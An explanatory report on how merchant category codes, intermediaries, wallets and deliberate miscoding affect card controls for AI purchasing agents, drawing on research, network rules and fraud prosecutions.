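### Inferring a merchant's category from its sales

Measuring how many codes are wrong requires knowing what each merchant really sells. Visiting shops, reading their websites or making test purchases works for a small sample but is expensive across a whole network. In *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020), Yeh, Zhuang and colleagues at Visa tried to infer the category from payment records, using data on 71,668 merchants and about 434 million customers from January 2017 to June 2019.

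Their model estimates the probability that a merchant belongs to each of 56 categories. For each of the 911 days, it takes ten figures on the merchant's business, including the number and value of approved and declined payments. These help it recognize patterns of business, which differ between categories. Restaurants tend to be busy at lunch and dinner, and hotels during holidays. The model also counts how many customers each merchant shares with others, because people who visit a cinema often buy ice cream nearby.

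The researchers trained the model on three-fifths of the merchants, used another fifth to choose its settings and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups five times. Its top prediction matched the recorded category for about 81 percent of the merchants in the test groups, and its top five predictions included that category for about 95 percent. The top prediction matched for 77 percent when the model used only the daily figures and for 65 percent when it used only shared customers.

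The remaining 19 percent are mismatches, which could mean that the merchant had the wrong code or that the model guessed badly, since Yeh and colleagues treated the recorded codes as correct. Many are probably bad guesses, because the sales patterns of restaurants, fast-food outlets and grocery stores overlapped. The 19 percent therefore doesn't measure how often category codes are wrong.

In another test, closer to the practical problem, the researchers gave a random false category to 10 percent of the merchants in the test group. They then flagged any merchant whose stated category wasn't among the model's top ten guesses. This caught 81 percent of the false categories. Of the 1,455 merchants flagged, 291 were flagged wrongly, so 80 percent of the flags were right.

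That 80 percent depends on the share of false codes the researchers put in. The test group had about 14,334 merchants, and the 291 false alarms were 2.3 percent of the merchants whose codes were left unchanged. If only 1 percent of merchants had false codes, the same method would catch about 116 of them and wrongly flag about 320 others, so only 27 percent of its flags would be right.

Real errors are also likely to be harder to spot than random ones. A random change might label a hospital as a fast-food outlet, but a careless acquirer is more likely to confuse two similar trades, and a rule that accepts any of ten likely categories would often miss that. The model would also have little history for a shop that opened last month, and an agent that searches the whole web for the best price may well buy from such a shop.

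Mastercard has pursued the same idea in a patent application, *Systems and Methods for Identifying a MCC-Misclassified Merchant* (Adler, Katzman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system that uses transaction records and a database of high-risk merchants. Newer commercial tools mostly read the merchant's website instead. G2's software suggests the three most likely codes and a human analyst confirms one, while LegitScript says its *MCC Detection* tool recommends a code within 30 seconds. Website checks can cover a new shop with no sales history, but they depend on the site showing what the merchant really sells. Neither company gives its tool's accuracy on its product page.

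### Audits of government purchase cards

US government agencies have long given employees purchase cards restricted by merchant category, and their auditors sometimes test how well the restrictions work. The NARA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the National Archives, examined 24 transactions with merchants whose codes weren't on the agency's standard list and had to be added to the cardholder's account. In 19 of the 24, the agency hadn't collected enough information from the cardholder to justify adding the code.

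This finding is about exceptions and doesn't measure whether the merchants had the right codes. The auditors also chose high-risk transactions to test, so 19 out of 24 is not an estimate for all of the agency's purchases. The case does show how a category restriction can weaken after it blocks a purchase. Suppose an agent can't pay for vehicle charging because the charger is wrongly coded as a utility (4900). If an administrator adds that code to the card and forgets to remove it, the agent can continue to use the card to pay any utility company.

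An earlier audit of the Interior Department led to 2016 recommendations that included verifying the codes' accuracy and checking that each card had the right restrictions. The list of recommendations from GSA SmartPay, the federal charge card program, doesn't include an error rate.

Senator Ernst's office published a request for the Government Accountability Office to examine how often federal cards pay merchants with high-risk codes, such as dating services. Such a count would include purchases that blocking those codes could have stopped. It would miss purchases from a dating site with a low-risk code, and it might include legitimate purchases from a merchant wrongly given a high-risk code.

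### Where the vendors' error rates come from

Several companies that sell payment software publish much larger estimates of how many codes are wrong. The estimates range from 15 percent to nearly half, but they measure different things.

The estimate of nearly half comes from G2. In Digital Transactions' *Miscoded Merchants Can Be a Seven-Figure Mistake*, two G2 employees write that nearly half of the codes in an average acquirer's portfolio either should be more specific or are missing. One of them, Primitivo (2023), makes the broader claim in *Nearly Half of Merchant Data is Probably Wrong. Here’s Why it Matters* that almost half of the information in a portfolio is probably missing or wrong. That could include a missing web address, and the headline leaves out the word "missing".

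Missing codes and overly general codes do not necessarily affect an agent's card. Mastercard requires acquirers to include a valid code when they submit a charge, so a code that is missing from an acquirer's files may still be in the payment messages. A code that is too general matters only if the card's rule treats it differently from the correct code. For example, a card limited to office-supply stores will decline a charge from a stationery shop coded as "miscellaneous retail", but a card that only blocks gambling will not.

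LegitScript says on its product page that its research suggests 40 percent of merchants have the wrong code. It also cites unnamed industry experts who estimate that $36 billion a year goes through under wrong codes. Both figures can be right only if these merchants are mostly small. Yeh and colleagues assumed that a payment network has a million merchants, based on the number of US retailers. If 400,000 of them shared $36 billion in sales, they would average $90,000 each a year. LegitScript doesn't state which country or merchants either figure covers, so this is only a rough check on their scale. But it suggests that the share of purchases with a wrong code could be far lower than the share of merchants, especially for an agent that buys mostly from large sellers.

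Tagada gives the lowest of these estimates, saying that 15 to 20 percent of small-business accounts have the wrong code when they open. It attributes the figure to a 2023 PYMNTS analysis but gives no title or link, so readers can't check the counting method. The figure also wouldn't include codes that become outdated later.

| Source | Claimed share | What it counts | Method given |
|---|---|---|---|
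| G2 employees in Digital Transactions | Nearly half | Codes that are missing or should be more specific | "Our experience" |
| Primitivo | Almost half | Merchant information that is missing or wrong | "Our data" |
| LegitScript | 40% | Merchants with the wrong code | "Our research" |
| Tagada | 15–20% | New small-business accounts with the wrong code | An analysis it doesn't link to |

G2 and LegitScript both sell services that find and correct wrong codes, so they benefit if acquirers believe the problem is large. But they have also seen many real portfolios, and their examples of how codes go wrong are plausible. LegitScript lists 5734, the code for computer software stores, among the most commonly misused. Software is an obvious thing to let agents buy, but a card that allows 5734 may also work at merchants that sell something else.

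### What a 5 percent error rate would do to 200 purchases

None of these sources supports a single error rate, so the 5 percent used here is only an illustration. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases that its owner wants, all from merchants whose correct codes are on the card's allow-list. If 5 percent of the purchases arrive with a wrong code, and none of those codes is on the list, the card would be expected to wrongly block 10 purchases (200 × 0.05).

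Some wrong codes will still be on the card's allowed list. If half of them are, perhaps because the company allows several related categories, the expected number of false blocks falls to 5. In general, the expected number is *N* × *e* × (1 − *s*), where *N* is the number of wanted purchases, *e* is the error rate and *s* is the share of wrong codes that the card allows anyway.

If *s* were zero, Tagada's rate would produce 30 to 40 false blocks, and LegitScript's would produce 80, or two out of every five legitimate purchases. A company would quickly notice if its card declined that many. Companies have used category restrictions on employee cards for decades, so probably either the error rate per purchase is well below 40 percent or most wrong codes are close enough to the right ones to pass.

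The number of false blocks can also vary widely between companies around the average of 10. If the agent makes its 200 purchases at 20 merchants, ten at each, a single wrong code causes ten false blocks. With a 5 percent chance of error at each merchant, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that all 20 codes are right and the company sees no false blocks. Another company with the same error rate might have every purchase from its most important supplier blocked.

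A block-list produces far fewer false blocks, because a wrong code stops a wanted purchase only if the code belongs to a blocked category. Ramp blocks 13 categories for agents, and Tagada says about 500 codes are in use. If wrong codes were spread evenly, the ten purchases with wrong codes would lead to about 0.26 false blocks, or roughly one in every 770 purchases. Real errors aren't spread evenly, but the gap between 10 and 0.26 is large enough that a block-list would probably still produce fewer false blocks.

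A block-list fails mainly when a forbidden merchant has a wrong code outside the blocked categories. If the agent tries to buy from forbidden merchants 20 times and 5 percent of them have such a code, one purchase gets through on average. The number of wrongly allowed purchases depends on how often the agent tries forbidden merchants, so it can't be predicted from the 200 wanted purchases. The error rate may also be higher among forbidden merchants, since some of them have a reason to want a false code. An allow-list is safer because a forbidden merchant gets through only if its wrong code is one of the few on the list.

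A company can estimate the error rate for its own agents. Zmuda recommends recording the code and the card's decision for every authorization, so that a charger with the wrong code shows up as a pattern of declines. A purchase wrongly approved because of the merchant's code looks like any other approved purchase, so someone would have to check approved merchants as well. If a company checked 200 randomly chosen merchants by hand and found ten wrong codes, the true rate would probably be between about 3 and 9 percent. Weighting each merchant by how often the agent buys there would bring the estimate closer to the share of the agent's purchases that involve a wrong code.

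## Network rules on payment facilitators, marketplaces and wallets

Even an accurate category code may describe a different company from the one the agent chose. For example, an agent might choose an ink cartridge from a small manufacturer, but the issuer receives the name and code of the marketplace, reseller or digital wallet that takes the payment. Visa and Mastercard have rules on which name and code each kind of intermediary must send.

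### Who counts as the merchant

According to Peach Payments, a payment processor, Visa treats a company as the merchant if it presents itself to the cardholder as the seller, mainly uses its own name, and offers recourse in a dispute. Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024) also lists as factors who owns or holds the goods and who books the full price, rather than a commission, as revenue.

In one of Visa's examples, a department store leases floor space to perfume companies. The companies own the perfume, but customers can pay for it at any till in the store, and the store handles disputes. The store is therefore the merchant, and a card locked to one of the perfume companies wouldn't work there.

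Many software makers sell online through a merchant of record, a company that takes the payment as the legal seller and passes on the maker's share. A merchant of record that meets Visa's conditions sends its own name and the code for its main business, so a card locked to the software maker would decline a purchase of the maker's product.

An app store could be a merchant or a marketplace. If it presents itself as the seller, it would send its own name, probably with one of the codes for digital goods (5815 to 5818). If customers can see that they are buying from a developer through the store, the store may count as a marketplace. In both cases it can leave out the developer's name, so the issuer may not know whose app the agent bought.

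Visa classifies each transaction separately, so a retailer that sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers can be the merchant for one product and a marketplace for another.

### Payment facilitators

A payment facilitator accepts cards on behalf of many smaller merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer. Visa requires it to assess each merchant's business and assign the most suitable code, so a florist and a bookshop that use the same facilitator should have different codes. Mastercard (2026) also requires a code for each merchant's main business, with some variations in the US, Canada and Latin America.

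Visa lets the facilitator send either the shop's name alone or its own name followed by an asterisk and the shop's name, depending on which the cardholder is more likely to recognize. Mastercard requires both names. The same shop could therefore appear as HARBOR INK on a company's Visa card and TERN\*HARBOR INK on its Mastercard, and a rule that requires an exact name match would fail on one of them.

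Long names make matching harder because Visa's name field holds only 25 characters. Visa shortens NEW YORK HOME HARDWARE DISTRIBUTORS to NEW YORK HOME HDW DISTR., which uses 24. Adding "TERN\*" would force the facilitator to shorten the name again.

Companies also use business payment providers to pay suppliers that don't accept cards. The provider charges the company's card and pays the supplier, usually by bank transfer. Both networks assign these payments the business services code (7399) and require the supplier's name to appear after the provider's. A category rule therefore can't distinguish a legal bill from a landscaping bill, but a rule on the supplier's name might. Mastercard also requires the buyer to agree, with some exceptions, that it can't file a chargeback if the supplier fails to deliver.

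### Marketplaces, delivery services and travel agencies

A marketplace brings buyers and sellers together under its own brand and handles payment for the sellers. Under its October 2025 manual, Visa still lets the marketplace send its own name alone or add the seller's name.

If all the sellers on a marketplace are in one line of business, the marketplace uses the code for that line. If it covers several, it may use 5262, the code for marketplaces. Visa's manual also allows the code for the line with the most sales, or separate codes for separate lines. A card limited to electronics stores could therefore work at a marketplace that sells mostly electronics, even when the agent is buying a garden chair.

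Visa gives restaurant delivery as an example of a marketplace with one line of business. A dinner order would show the delivery service's name and a restaurant code. If the service later added groceries and flowers, it could switch to the marketplace code, 5262, and a restaurants-only card would stop working for dinner orders placed through it.

Some sites that look like marketplaces don't count as marketplaces. Visa describes a site for vintage car parts where each seller arranges its own payments, so the issuer receives the individual seller's name and code. An agent might see little difference between this site and one that handles the payments itself.

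Mastercard's rule on "platform merchants" covers sites that accept cards for sellers who don't accept cards there themselves. The platform is the merchant, so its name and main business should appear in the payment message. The platform must stop sellers from displaying another company's name on the site, but the rule doesn't require it to send the seller's name to the issuer.

Visa also uses the marketplace's country as the merchant location, even when the seller is in another country, so a card limited to US merchants would work for an order from an overseas seller on a US marketplace.

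Travel agencies follow different rules, because Visa bars marketplaces from working with them. In one of Visa's examples, a Canadian agency sells a flight from Australia to South Africa on an Australian airline. The payment record shows the airline's name but gives Canada as the location. A card limited to Australian merchants would not work for this purchase.

If the agency sells the ticket as the merchant, the record should instead show the agency's name, presumably with the travel agency code (4722). A card that allows only airlines and hotels, like the one in Stripe's travel example, would decline the booking. The card could therefore block a legitimate purchase when an AI agent finds the same flight cheaper through an agency.

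### Wallets and the gap in the record

The effect of a digital wallet depends on how it handles the money. A pass-through wallet, such as a typical phone wallet, only sends the card details to the seller. The seller's name and category code reach the issuer as usual, and Visa doesn't allow the wallet's name in the merchant name field.

A staged wallet can hold a balance and can also charge the customer's card at the moment of purchase. Visa (2024) has separate rules for the two cases:

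- **Loading a balance.** The record shows the wallet's name and code 6051, which Visa uses for certain businesses that aren't financial institutions. The acquirer DECTA lists 6540 for the same kind of load with a Mastercard.
- **Charging the card during a purchase.** The record shows the wallet's name, an asterisk and the seller's name, along with the code for the seller's business. Mastercard has a similar rule.

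A category rule or seller lock on the card can't check a payment that the agent makes from a stored wallet balance. The issuer approved the card payment that loaded the wallet, perhaps weeks earlier, and gets no request when the wallet pays the seller.

The networks have narrowed this gap for some high-risk purchases. Under Mastercard's rules, a wallet can't use code 6540 for money that may later be spent on gambling, prescription drugs, tobacco or certain other products. It has to keep that money separate and load it under the matching category code. Visa also lets wallets keep separate balances, but a wallet that can't must use the high-risk seller's code for every load. A card that blocks gambling could then decline a load meant for an ordinary purchase, such as printer ink.

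Wallets can also split a charge. In Visa's example, a customer with $25 in a wallet makes a $100 purchase. The wallet might charge the card $100, $75 or three separate amounts of $25. If the card had a $40 cap per transaction, the issuer would decline the $100 or $75 charge but could approve all three $25 charges, so the agent could make the $100 purchase despite the cap. A daily cap of $40 would block the second $25 charge.

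Some wallets that hold only preloaded money come with their own prepaid card. An agent that loads such a wallet from a restricted card can then spend the money at other merchants without the restricted card's category limits. Prepaid gift cards create a similar problem, because Mastercard lets an office-supply store sell them under its usual category code and the agent can then spend them elsewhere.

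### Buying a $30 cartridge three ways

Suppose Harbor Ink, a small manufacturer, sells a cartridge for $30. An agent with a Visa card can buy it on Harbor Ink's own site, which uses a facilitator called Tern, or on a marketplace called Bigshelf. It can also pay from a Pocketly wallet, which it loaded with $50 the day before. All the names are invented. If everyone follows Visa's rules, the issuer should receive the following information:

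| Information | Harbor Ink's site | Bigshelf | Pocketly balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant name | HARBOR INK or TERN\*HARBOR INK | BIGSHELF, with Harbor Ink's name optional | POCKETLY, on the load |
| Category code | 5943 (office-supply stores) | 5262 (marketplaces) | 6051, on the load |
| Special identifiers | One for Tern and one for Harbor Ink | One for Bigshelf | One for Pocketly, on the load |
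| Amount | $30 | $30 | $50 on the load, then nothing at purchase |
| Who handles a dispute | Harbor Ink | Bigshelf | Pocketly |

The next table applies three card controls one at a time. The seller lock uses the identifier from an earlier purchase on Harbor Ink's site.

| Control | Harbor Ink's site | Bigshelf | Loading Pocketly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-supply stores only | Approved | Declined | Declined |
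| Locked to Harbor Ink | Approved | Declined | Declined |
| $40 cap per purchase | Approved | Approved | Declined |

The buyer wants the same cartridge in every case, so all five declines are false blocks. The buyer could avoid them by removing the seller lock, adding codes 5262 and 6051, and raising the cap to $50. But the agent could then buy anything up to $50 from any seller on Bigshelf, or load Pocketly and spend the money at any shop that accepts it.

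If Pocketly already had a balance, none of the three controls would affect the purchase. If it were empty and charged the card $30 during the purchase, the issuer should receive POCKETLY\*HARBOR INK and code 5943. The category rule and the cap would approve the charge. The seller lock would probably decline it because Visa treats the wallet as the merchant, but a rule that matched Harbor Ink's name could approve it.

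A monthly cap on the card gives the most reliable protection across the three methods. It can't control where the agent spends a wallet balance, but it limits how much the agent can load into the wallet from the card. The company should count the full $50 as spent when the agent loads it, even though $20 remains after the cartridge purchase.

### Locks that admit too much or break too easily

If a card is locked to a marketplace, an agent can use it to buy any product from any seller there, except those that the marketplace or network bans. Visa gives the example of a marketplace for sheep farmers that has several hundred sellers and lets customers buy from more than one of them in a single transaction. If a company locked a card to this marketplace so that its agent could buy fencing, the agent could also buy from all the other sellers.

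If the marketplace sends the seller's name, the company's server can check the text after the asterisk. But the name is optional, so a missing name doesn't mean the agent chose the wrong seller. Without the name, the server would have to decline some purchases the company wanted or approve some it couldn't check.

A lock on a small seller fails in the opposite way, by blocking a purchase it should allow. Mastercard assigns the facilitator's identifier, and the facilitator assigns the shop's. If Harbor Ink leaves Tern for another facilitator called Finch, it gets a new shop identifier, and its name changes from TERN\*HARBOR INK to FINCH\*HARBOR INK. Finch also has to assess the business itself and might choose a different category code. The agent sees the same website and cartridge, but the card declines the purchase because it is still locked to the seller's old details.

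A lock on the words "HARBOR INK" would still work after the change if Finch shortened the name in the same way. Mastercard requires facilitators to make sure a merchant's name doesn't belong to another company, which gives some protection against impostors. A lock on Tern's identifier would be much too broad because it would allow every shop that uses Tern.

Some newer payment credentials don't need a saved identifier. With a Link Pay Token from Stripe, the agent reads the merchant's account ID from the checkout page each time it buys, and Link uses that ID to identify the seller. This helps if a shop changes accounts but keeps using a supported checkout. If the shop switches to an unsupported one, the agent may have to use a virtual card. On a marketplace, the account may belong to the marketplace instead of the seller, so the token might not limit which sellers the agent can buy from.

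### When a marketplace offers better protection

A company might still prefer its agent to use a marketplace. The marketplace knows which product the agent ordered, who sells it and where it will go, while the card issuer often knows only the total. If the marketplace lets the company review orders before payment, the company can catch mistakes such as a color cartridge ordered instead of a black one.

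Mastercard also requires a marketplace to verify its sellers' identities, monitor their sales, and have fraud controls that include detecting counterfeit goods. The marketplace must manage cardholder disputes over its sellers' transactions. If the agent instead buys directly from several hundred small shops, the company may have to deal with each shop's return policy and customer service desk.

A marketplace's own return policy may also cover mistakes that a chargeback doesn't. In Visa's sheep-farming example, the marketplace sets the policy for all its sellers. If an agent orders the wrong fencing and the policy allows returns for any reason, the company can get a refund without showing that the seller was at fault. Returning goods still takes time, and the company may have to pay for shipping.

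This is a good reason to combine a marketplace lock with the marketplace's own order controls. The lock keeps the agent on a site where the company can inspect the basket, and the cap limits the loss if the inspection fails. A marketplace without order controls or a generous return policy offers much less protection. It may also have little reason to discourage purchases the buyer will keep, since marketplaces usually earn a commission on each sale.

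### Whether companies follow the rules

The networks' rules describe the data an issuer should receive, but a facilitator may still assign a code carelessly, and a dishonest merchant may set up a false storefront to hide what it sells. DECTA's instructions repeat the networks' naming and coding requirements, which suggests that at least one acquirer passes them on but doesn't show how well its customers follow them.

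The two G2 employees report in Digital Transactions that their firm has seen penalties of up to seven figures against acquirers for wrongly coded merchants. This suggests that some errors are serious enough for networks to act on, but it doesn't show how common such errors are or whether merchants that use facilitators have more of them.

Mastercard collects data that could help show what share of intermediary payments carry the right merchant name and category code. Acquirers must send it a quarterly report with each facilitator merchant's name, category codes, sales and chargebacks for payments that it doesn't process itself. For payments on its own network, it generally accepts the identifiers in the payment messages instead. An auditor could compare a sample of these records with what the merchants sell. Neither the rulebook nor the G2 employees' account includes the result of such a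 comparison, so the share remains unclear.

A company can run a small version of this test before giving an agent a card. It could place a cheap order through each shop, marketplace and wallet the agent is likely to use, then record the name, code and identifier that reach the issuer. For wallets, it should test a load and a purchase with an empty balance. Repeating the orders every few months would show which sellers have changed facilitators or codes.

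## Court cases and test purchases on deliberate miscoding

Some merchants lie to banks about what they sell. In deliberate miscoding, a merchant or its acquirer knowingly uses the wrong category code. In transaction laundering, which US agencies usually call credit card laundering, a business runs its sales through another business's merchant account. The other business may be a real shop or a shell company created for the purpose.

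Miscoding and transaction laundering often occur together, but each can happen alone. Suppose a company blocks pharmacies on its agent's card. An online pharmacy with its own account under the cosmetics code gets past the block through miscoding alone. If the pharmacy instead launders its sales through another pharmacy's account, the code is right and the block works, but a rule against the seller's name would fail.

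### Why merchants lie

One motive for miscoding is money, as in Yeh and colleagues' example of a high-risk merchant that claims a low-risk category to avoid higher processing fees. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a low-risk shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale, while a processor that caters to high-risk merchants might charge 10 percent or more. High-risk processors also commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months, in case customers dispute their purchases.

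Other merchants can't get an account honestly, because their goods are illegal or an acquirer has already dropped them over fraud or chargebacks. A complaint by the FTC (2024), the US consumer protection agency, describes laundering as a way around the card networks' monitoring programs. The complaint is about a group that allegedly managed more than a hundred merchant accounts through shell companies.

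Merchants also send false category codes to get past issuers' blocks. This motive matters most for an agent's card, because blocking a category gives merchants in it a reason to miscode.

### The poker and cannabis prosecutions

In April 2011, US prosecutors unsealed charges against eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. The charges included bank fraud, money laundering and illegal gambling, and the government sought at least $3 billion in penalties and forfeiture, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals Of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011).

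According to the Justice Department's *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Visa and Mastercard began requiring acquirers to put a special code on internet gambling payments in about 2001. Some US issuers then began declining every payment with that code, and most US banks were doing so by October 2006. Ramp's ban on gambling by agents relies on the same kind of code.

The government alleged that the poker companies got past these blocks by setting up fake online shops, including florists and pet supply stores, and charging gamblers' cards through them without the gambling code. The companies also allegedly used prepaid cards that gamblers could load from an ordinary credit card. As with a wallet balance, the credit card's issuer approved the load but never saw the payment to the poker site.

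The blocks still made business harder for the poker companies. The networks often discovered a fake shop after a while and shut it down, so the companies kept others in reserve. One Absolute Poker document from 2007 listed about twenty. The complaint alleges that the companies still couldn't process card payments consistently and turned increasingly to electronic checks drawn on bank accounts.

The false names also confused customers. According to a 2009 PokerStars document, the company's payments could appear under 30 or more merchant names at once. Players told their banks that they had never bought anything from a bicycle shop, and chargebacks rose. A company reading its AI agent's card statement would be even less likely to recognize such a name, because the agent made the purchase.

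PokerStars later settled the government's civil charges for $731 million, according to *DOJ Online Poker Settlement Unleashes Two Top Brands*. The indictment and complaint contain only allegations. A later cannabis case is stronger proof that the method works, because a jury heard the evidence.

That case involved Eaze, a San Francisco app for ordering cannabis. Many US banks and the card networks didn't allow cannabis payments. According to Law360's *SDNY Jury Convicts 2 Of Tricking Banks On Pot Transactions*, fake websites and dummy companies let Eaze take more than $150 million in such payments between 2016 and 2019.

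According to the Justice Department's *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million*, trial evidence showed that Hamid Akhavan led the scheme and Ruben Weigand dealt with the acquiring banks. They and others used more than a dozen fake merchants that claimed to sell goods such as dog products, diving gear and face cream. The false category codes included those for freight carriers, jewelry, stenographic services, department stores, music stores and cosmetics. Some of the fake merchants' websites looked ordinary to a bank investigator but sent Eaze customers to a page that explained the charge.

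In March 2021, after a four-week trial and about six hours of deliberation, the jury convicted both men. The charge was conspiracy to commit bank fraud (U.S. District Court, 2021). The judge sentenced Akhavan to 30 months in prison and Weigand to 15, and ordered Akhavan to forfeit about $17.2 million. Akhavan's lawyer told reporters that the banks "were, and remain, complicit" (Retail Banker International). The jury rejected the defense, but the argument raises a question about incentives, since an issuer earns a fee on every purchase it approves.

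Eaze's customers knew they were buying cannabis, and poker players knew they were gambling, so the false data misled only the banks. If an agent bought from such a site, the data would also mislead the card's owner, who relies on the bank to apply the category rule.

The agent saw the real website, which gives its owner one advantage over the banks. If the agent's software records the page where it paid, the company's server can compare that site with the merchant name in the authorization request. A cannabis app billing as a diving shop would stand out. The check would also flag honest shops that trade under one name and bill under another, so a person would have to review the mismatches.

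### Processors that let false merchants in

Acquirers and processors are supposed to find out what a merchant sells before giving it an account. The FTC has recently brought several cases against companies that it says did this badly.

Humboldt Merchant Services, which specializes in merchants that other processors reject, agreed in 2026 to pay $12 million. The FTC alleged that it processed about $100 million through more than 1,000 sham accounts between 2021 and 2023, according to Payments Dive. That averages less than $100,000 per account, so each one could look like a small shop's. Humboldt admitted no wrongdoing and said the events took place under former leadership.

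A week earlier, the payment processor Nuvei had agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle FTC claims. The FTC alleged that Nuvei processed more than $30 million for Reimage, an offshore tech-support scam, from 2017 to 2023. Visa told Nuvei in early 2020 about allegations that Reimage was impersonating Microsoft with fake virus warnings, according to Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening*. The FTC alleged that Nuvei later increased its processing for Reimage, and that spreading the payments over several accounts helped keep each account below the card networks' monitoring thresholds.

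Reimage also used Paddle, which sells software as a merchant of record. In June 2025, Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and accept a permanent ban on processing payments for tech-support telemarketers (FTC, 2025). The FTC alleged that Paddle opened accounts as a reseller and then used them to process payments for many unrelated merchants (Insurance Journal, 2025). If a company had set its agent's card to allow charges under Paddle's name because a software supplier billed through Paddle, the card might also have allowed charges from the scam.

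Even a court order may not fix the problem. In 2015 the processor Cliq, then called Cardflex, agreed to conditions on how it ran its business after the FTC accused it of helping to process unauthorized payments that cost consumers $26 million, according to the U.S. District Court. In May 2026 the court held Cliq and two other defendants in contempt and ordered them to pay $6.5 million. They had ignored evidence of shell companies and accepted "obviously false" websites on merchants' applications, the FTC (2026) announced.

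These cases mainly involve sham accounts and poor screening, and there is no mention of false category codes in the announcements or news reports. A shell company can have the same code as the business behind it. The cases are therefore better evidence that a merchant's name can't be trusted than that its category can't.

### Test purchases from spam-advertised shops

A test purchase can show which merchant category code reaches the issuer. McCoy and colleagues studied online shops that sold pharmaceuticals and counterfeit software, often advertised through spam. Forty "affiliate programs" ran the shops' payment systems and paid outside advertisers a commission. The researchers tried to place 676 orders over more than two years, and 429 went through. Card issuers gave them the full record of each payment, including the acquirer and the merchant's name.

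The payments went through only 30 acquiring banks, and some processed just one or two orders. In an earlier round of 76 purchases, the same research group had found even greater concentration, with three banks handling payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods it studied.

Most of the codes in the earlier round were correct. Every software seller used the code for computer software stores, and 85 percent of the pharmacy purchases had the drugstore code. But one pharmacy repeatedly used 5732, the code for electronics stores. The buyer of the ink cartridge put that code on the card's allow-list, so the card could have paid for that pharmacy's pills.

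In 2010 about 10 percent of the pharmacy payments had the wrong code. In June 2011 Visa classified the two main pharmacy codes as high-risk and tightened its rules for online merchants that used them. Over the last eight months of the study, almost half of the pharmacy payments had a wrong code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months the share was close to 70 percent.

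A card that blocked pharmacies would therefore have stopped about nine in ten of these purchases in 2010 but only three in ten by mid-2012. The mid-2012 miss rate of about 70 percent is far higher than the 5 percent error rate used earlier to illustrate honest mistakes.

Visa's rules may not explain the whole increase. Brand owners' complaints also closed many accounts in that period and may have pushed sellers toward banks willing to miscode. The 70 percent figure covers only two months of a study with 299 pharmacy purchases, so it probably rests on a few dozen orders at most, and the study used only Visa cards. Still, the timing suggests that sellers hid their category once an honest code became expensive. Wider use of category blocks on agents' cards could also lead sellers to miscode, although these cards are probably too small a share of sales to matter yet.

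The next table shows how false merchant data could get past several of the cards described in earlier examples.

| What the merchant sold | What the issuer saw | Card that could approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Online poker (alleged) | A flower or pet supply shop | Any card that only blocks gambling |
| Cannabis | A department store | A card that allows department stores |
| Pharmaceuticals | A grocery store | The card for office coffee and milk, if limited to groceries |
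| Pharmaceuticals | An electronics store | The ink cartridge card |
| Counterfeit software | A car rental agency in Spain | A travel card that includes car rental |

An allow-list also protects better than a block-list against deliberate miscoding, because a dishonest merchant usually won't know which few codes the company chose. The protection is weakest for common categories such as groceries, which many companies allow.

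### What happened after complaints

Brand owners also made test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts to the card networks. The networks then told the acquiring banks to act or face fines. In all but a few cases, the account stopped appearing in the researchers' purchases within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues looked at what happened to the next order they placed with the same program after an account went out of use. The table compares accounts that had received complaints with those that hadn't.

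| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to another bank. Switching can be expensive for sellers, because the old bank may keep the revenue it has held back, in many cases more than $1 million. But the share of sellers whose later orders all failed was only slightly higher after a complaint. Closing a seller's account may therefore help a company with an AI agent only briefly. The same website can return with a new merchant name, identifier and category code, and a block on the old details won't stop it.

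Complaints worked better when a brand owner kept making them. One large software company pursued every program selling counterfeit copies of its products, and each new account as it appeared. Several programs closed, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. Two other programs survived by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands.

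Sellers also tried to keep investigators from buying. Some phoned new customers or asked for identity documents, and one began asking for a prescription. An agent might fail such checks, which would accidentally protect its owner. The checks make new studies harder, and no more recent public study seems to compare card records with purchases from such shops. The figures from 2010 to 2012 show how sellers responded then and may be a poor guide to the share of false codes in 2026.

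### How networks look for false merchants

Visa's 2011 changes required banks signing up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital and a good record in Visa's risk programs. Visa also raised its fines and, from December 2011, required payment providers and sales organizations that dealt in high-risk goods to register. Humboldt's settlement bars it from processing payments for merchants on Mastercard's list of those flagged for excessive chargebacks or fraud.

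Website checks and test purchases can miss a false merchant. In the cannabis scheme, investigators who checked a website saw a plausible shop, and a test purchase from that shop might not have revealed the cannabis sales. To find them, an investigator would have had to start at Eaze and follow the payment, as McCoy and colleagues did with spam-advertised shops.

Payment patterns can expose a merchant that passes these checks, and the model built by Yeh and colleagues relies on them. A pet supply shop, for example, should have many repeat customers who buy food every few weeks. If most of its payments are round sums made late at night by people whose other spending resembles that of gamblers, it may be selling something other than pet supplies.

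A launderer with spare fake shops can switch accounts before a pattern becomes clear. Mixing false sales with real ones makes detection even harder. If the Spanish rental agency had thousands of genuine customers, a few software sales might barely have changed its figures.

### How likely an agent is to find one

Court cases and test purchases prove that a category block can fail when a merchant lies about its business. They don't show how often an ordinary buyer meets such a merchant, because prosecutors choose from schemes they have already found, and McCoy and colleagues deliberately bought from suspicious shops.

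Estimates of the total amount of deliberate miscoding are weak. The $36 billion a year that LegitScript cites for sales under wrong codes includes accidental as well as deliberate miscoding. If spread evenly over three years, the alleged Humboldt payments came to about $33 million a year, and it would take roughly 1,100 operations of that size to reach $36 billion. Many schemes may go undetected, but nobody can work out the total from the ones that reached court.

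An agent's risk depends mostly on how it finds sellers. An agent that reorders from known suppliers should rarely encounter a false merchant. One that searches the web for the lowest price is more exposed, because the shops in these studies also advertised through search results.

A false code may not be the main danger for an agent buying software. In the first round of test purchases, every counterfeit software seller used the correct code for a software store, so a card limited to that category would have allowed purchases from all of them.

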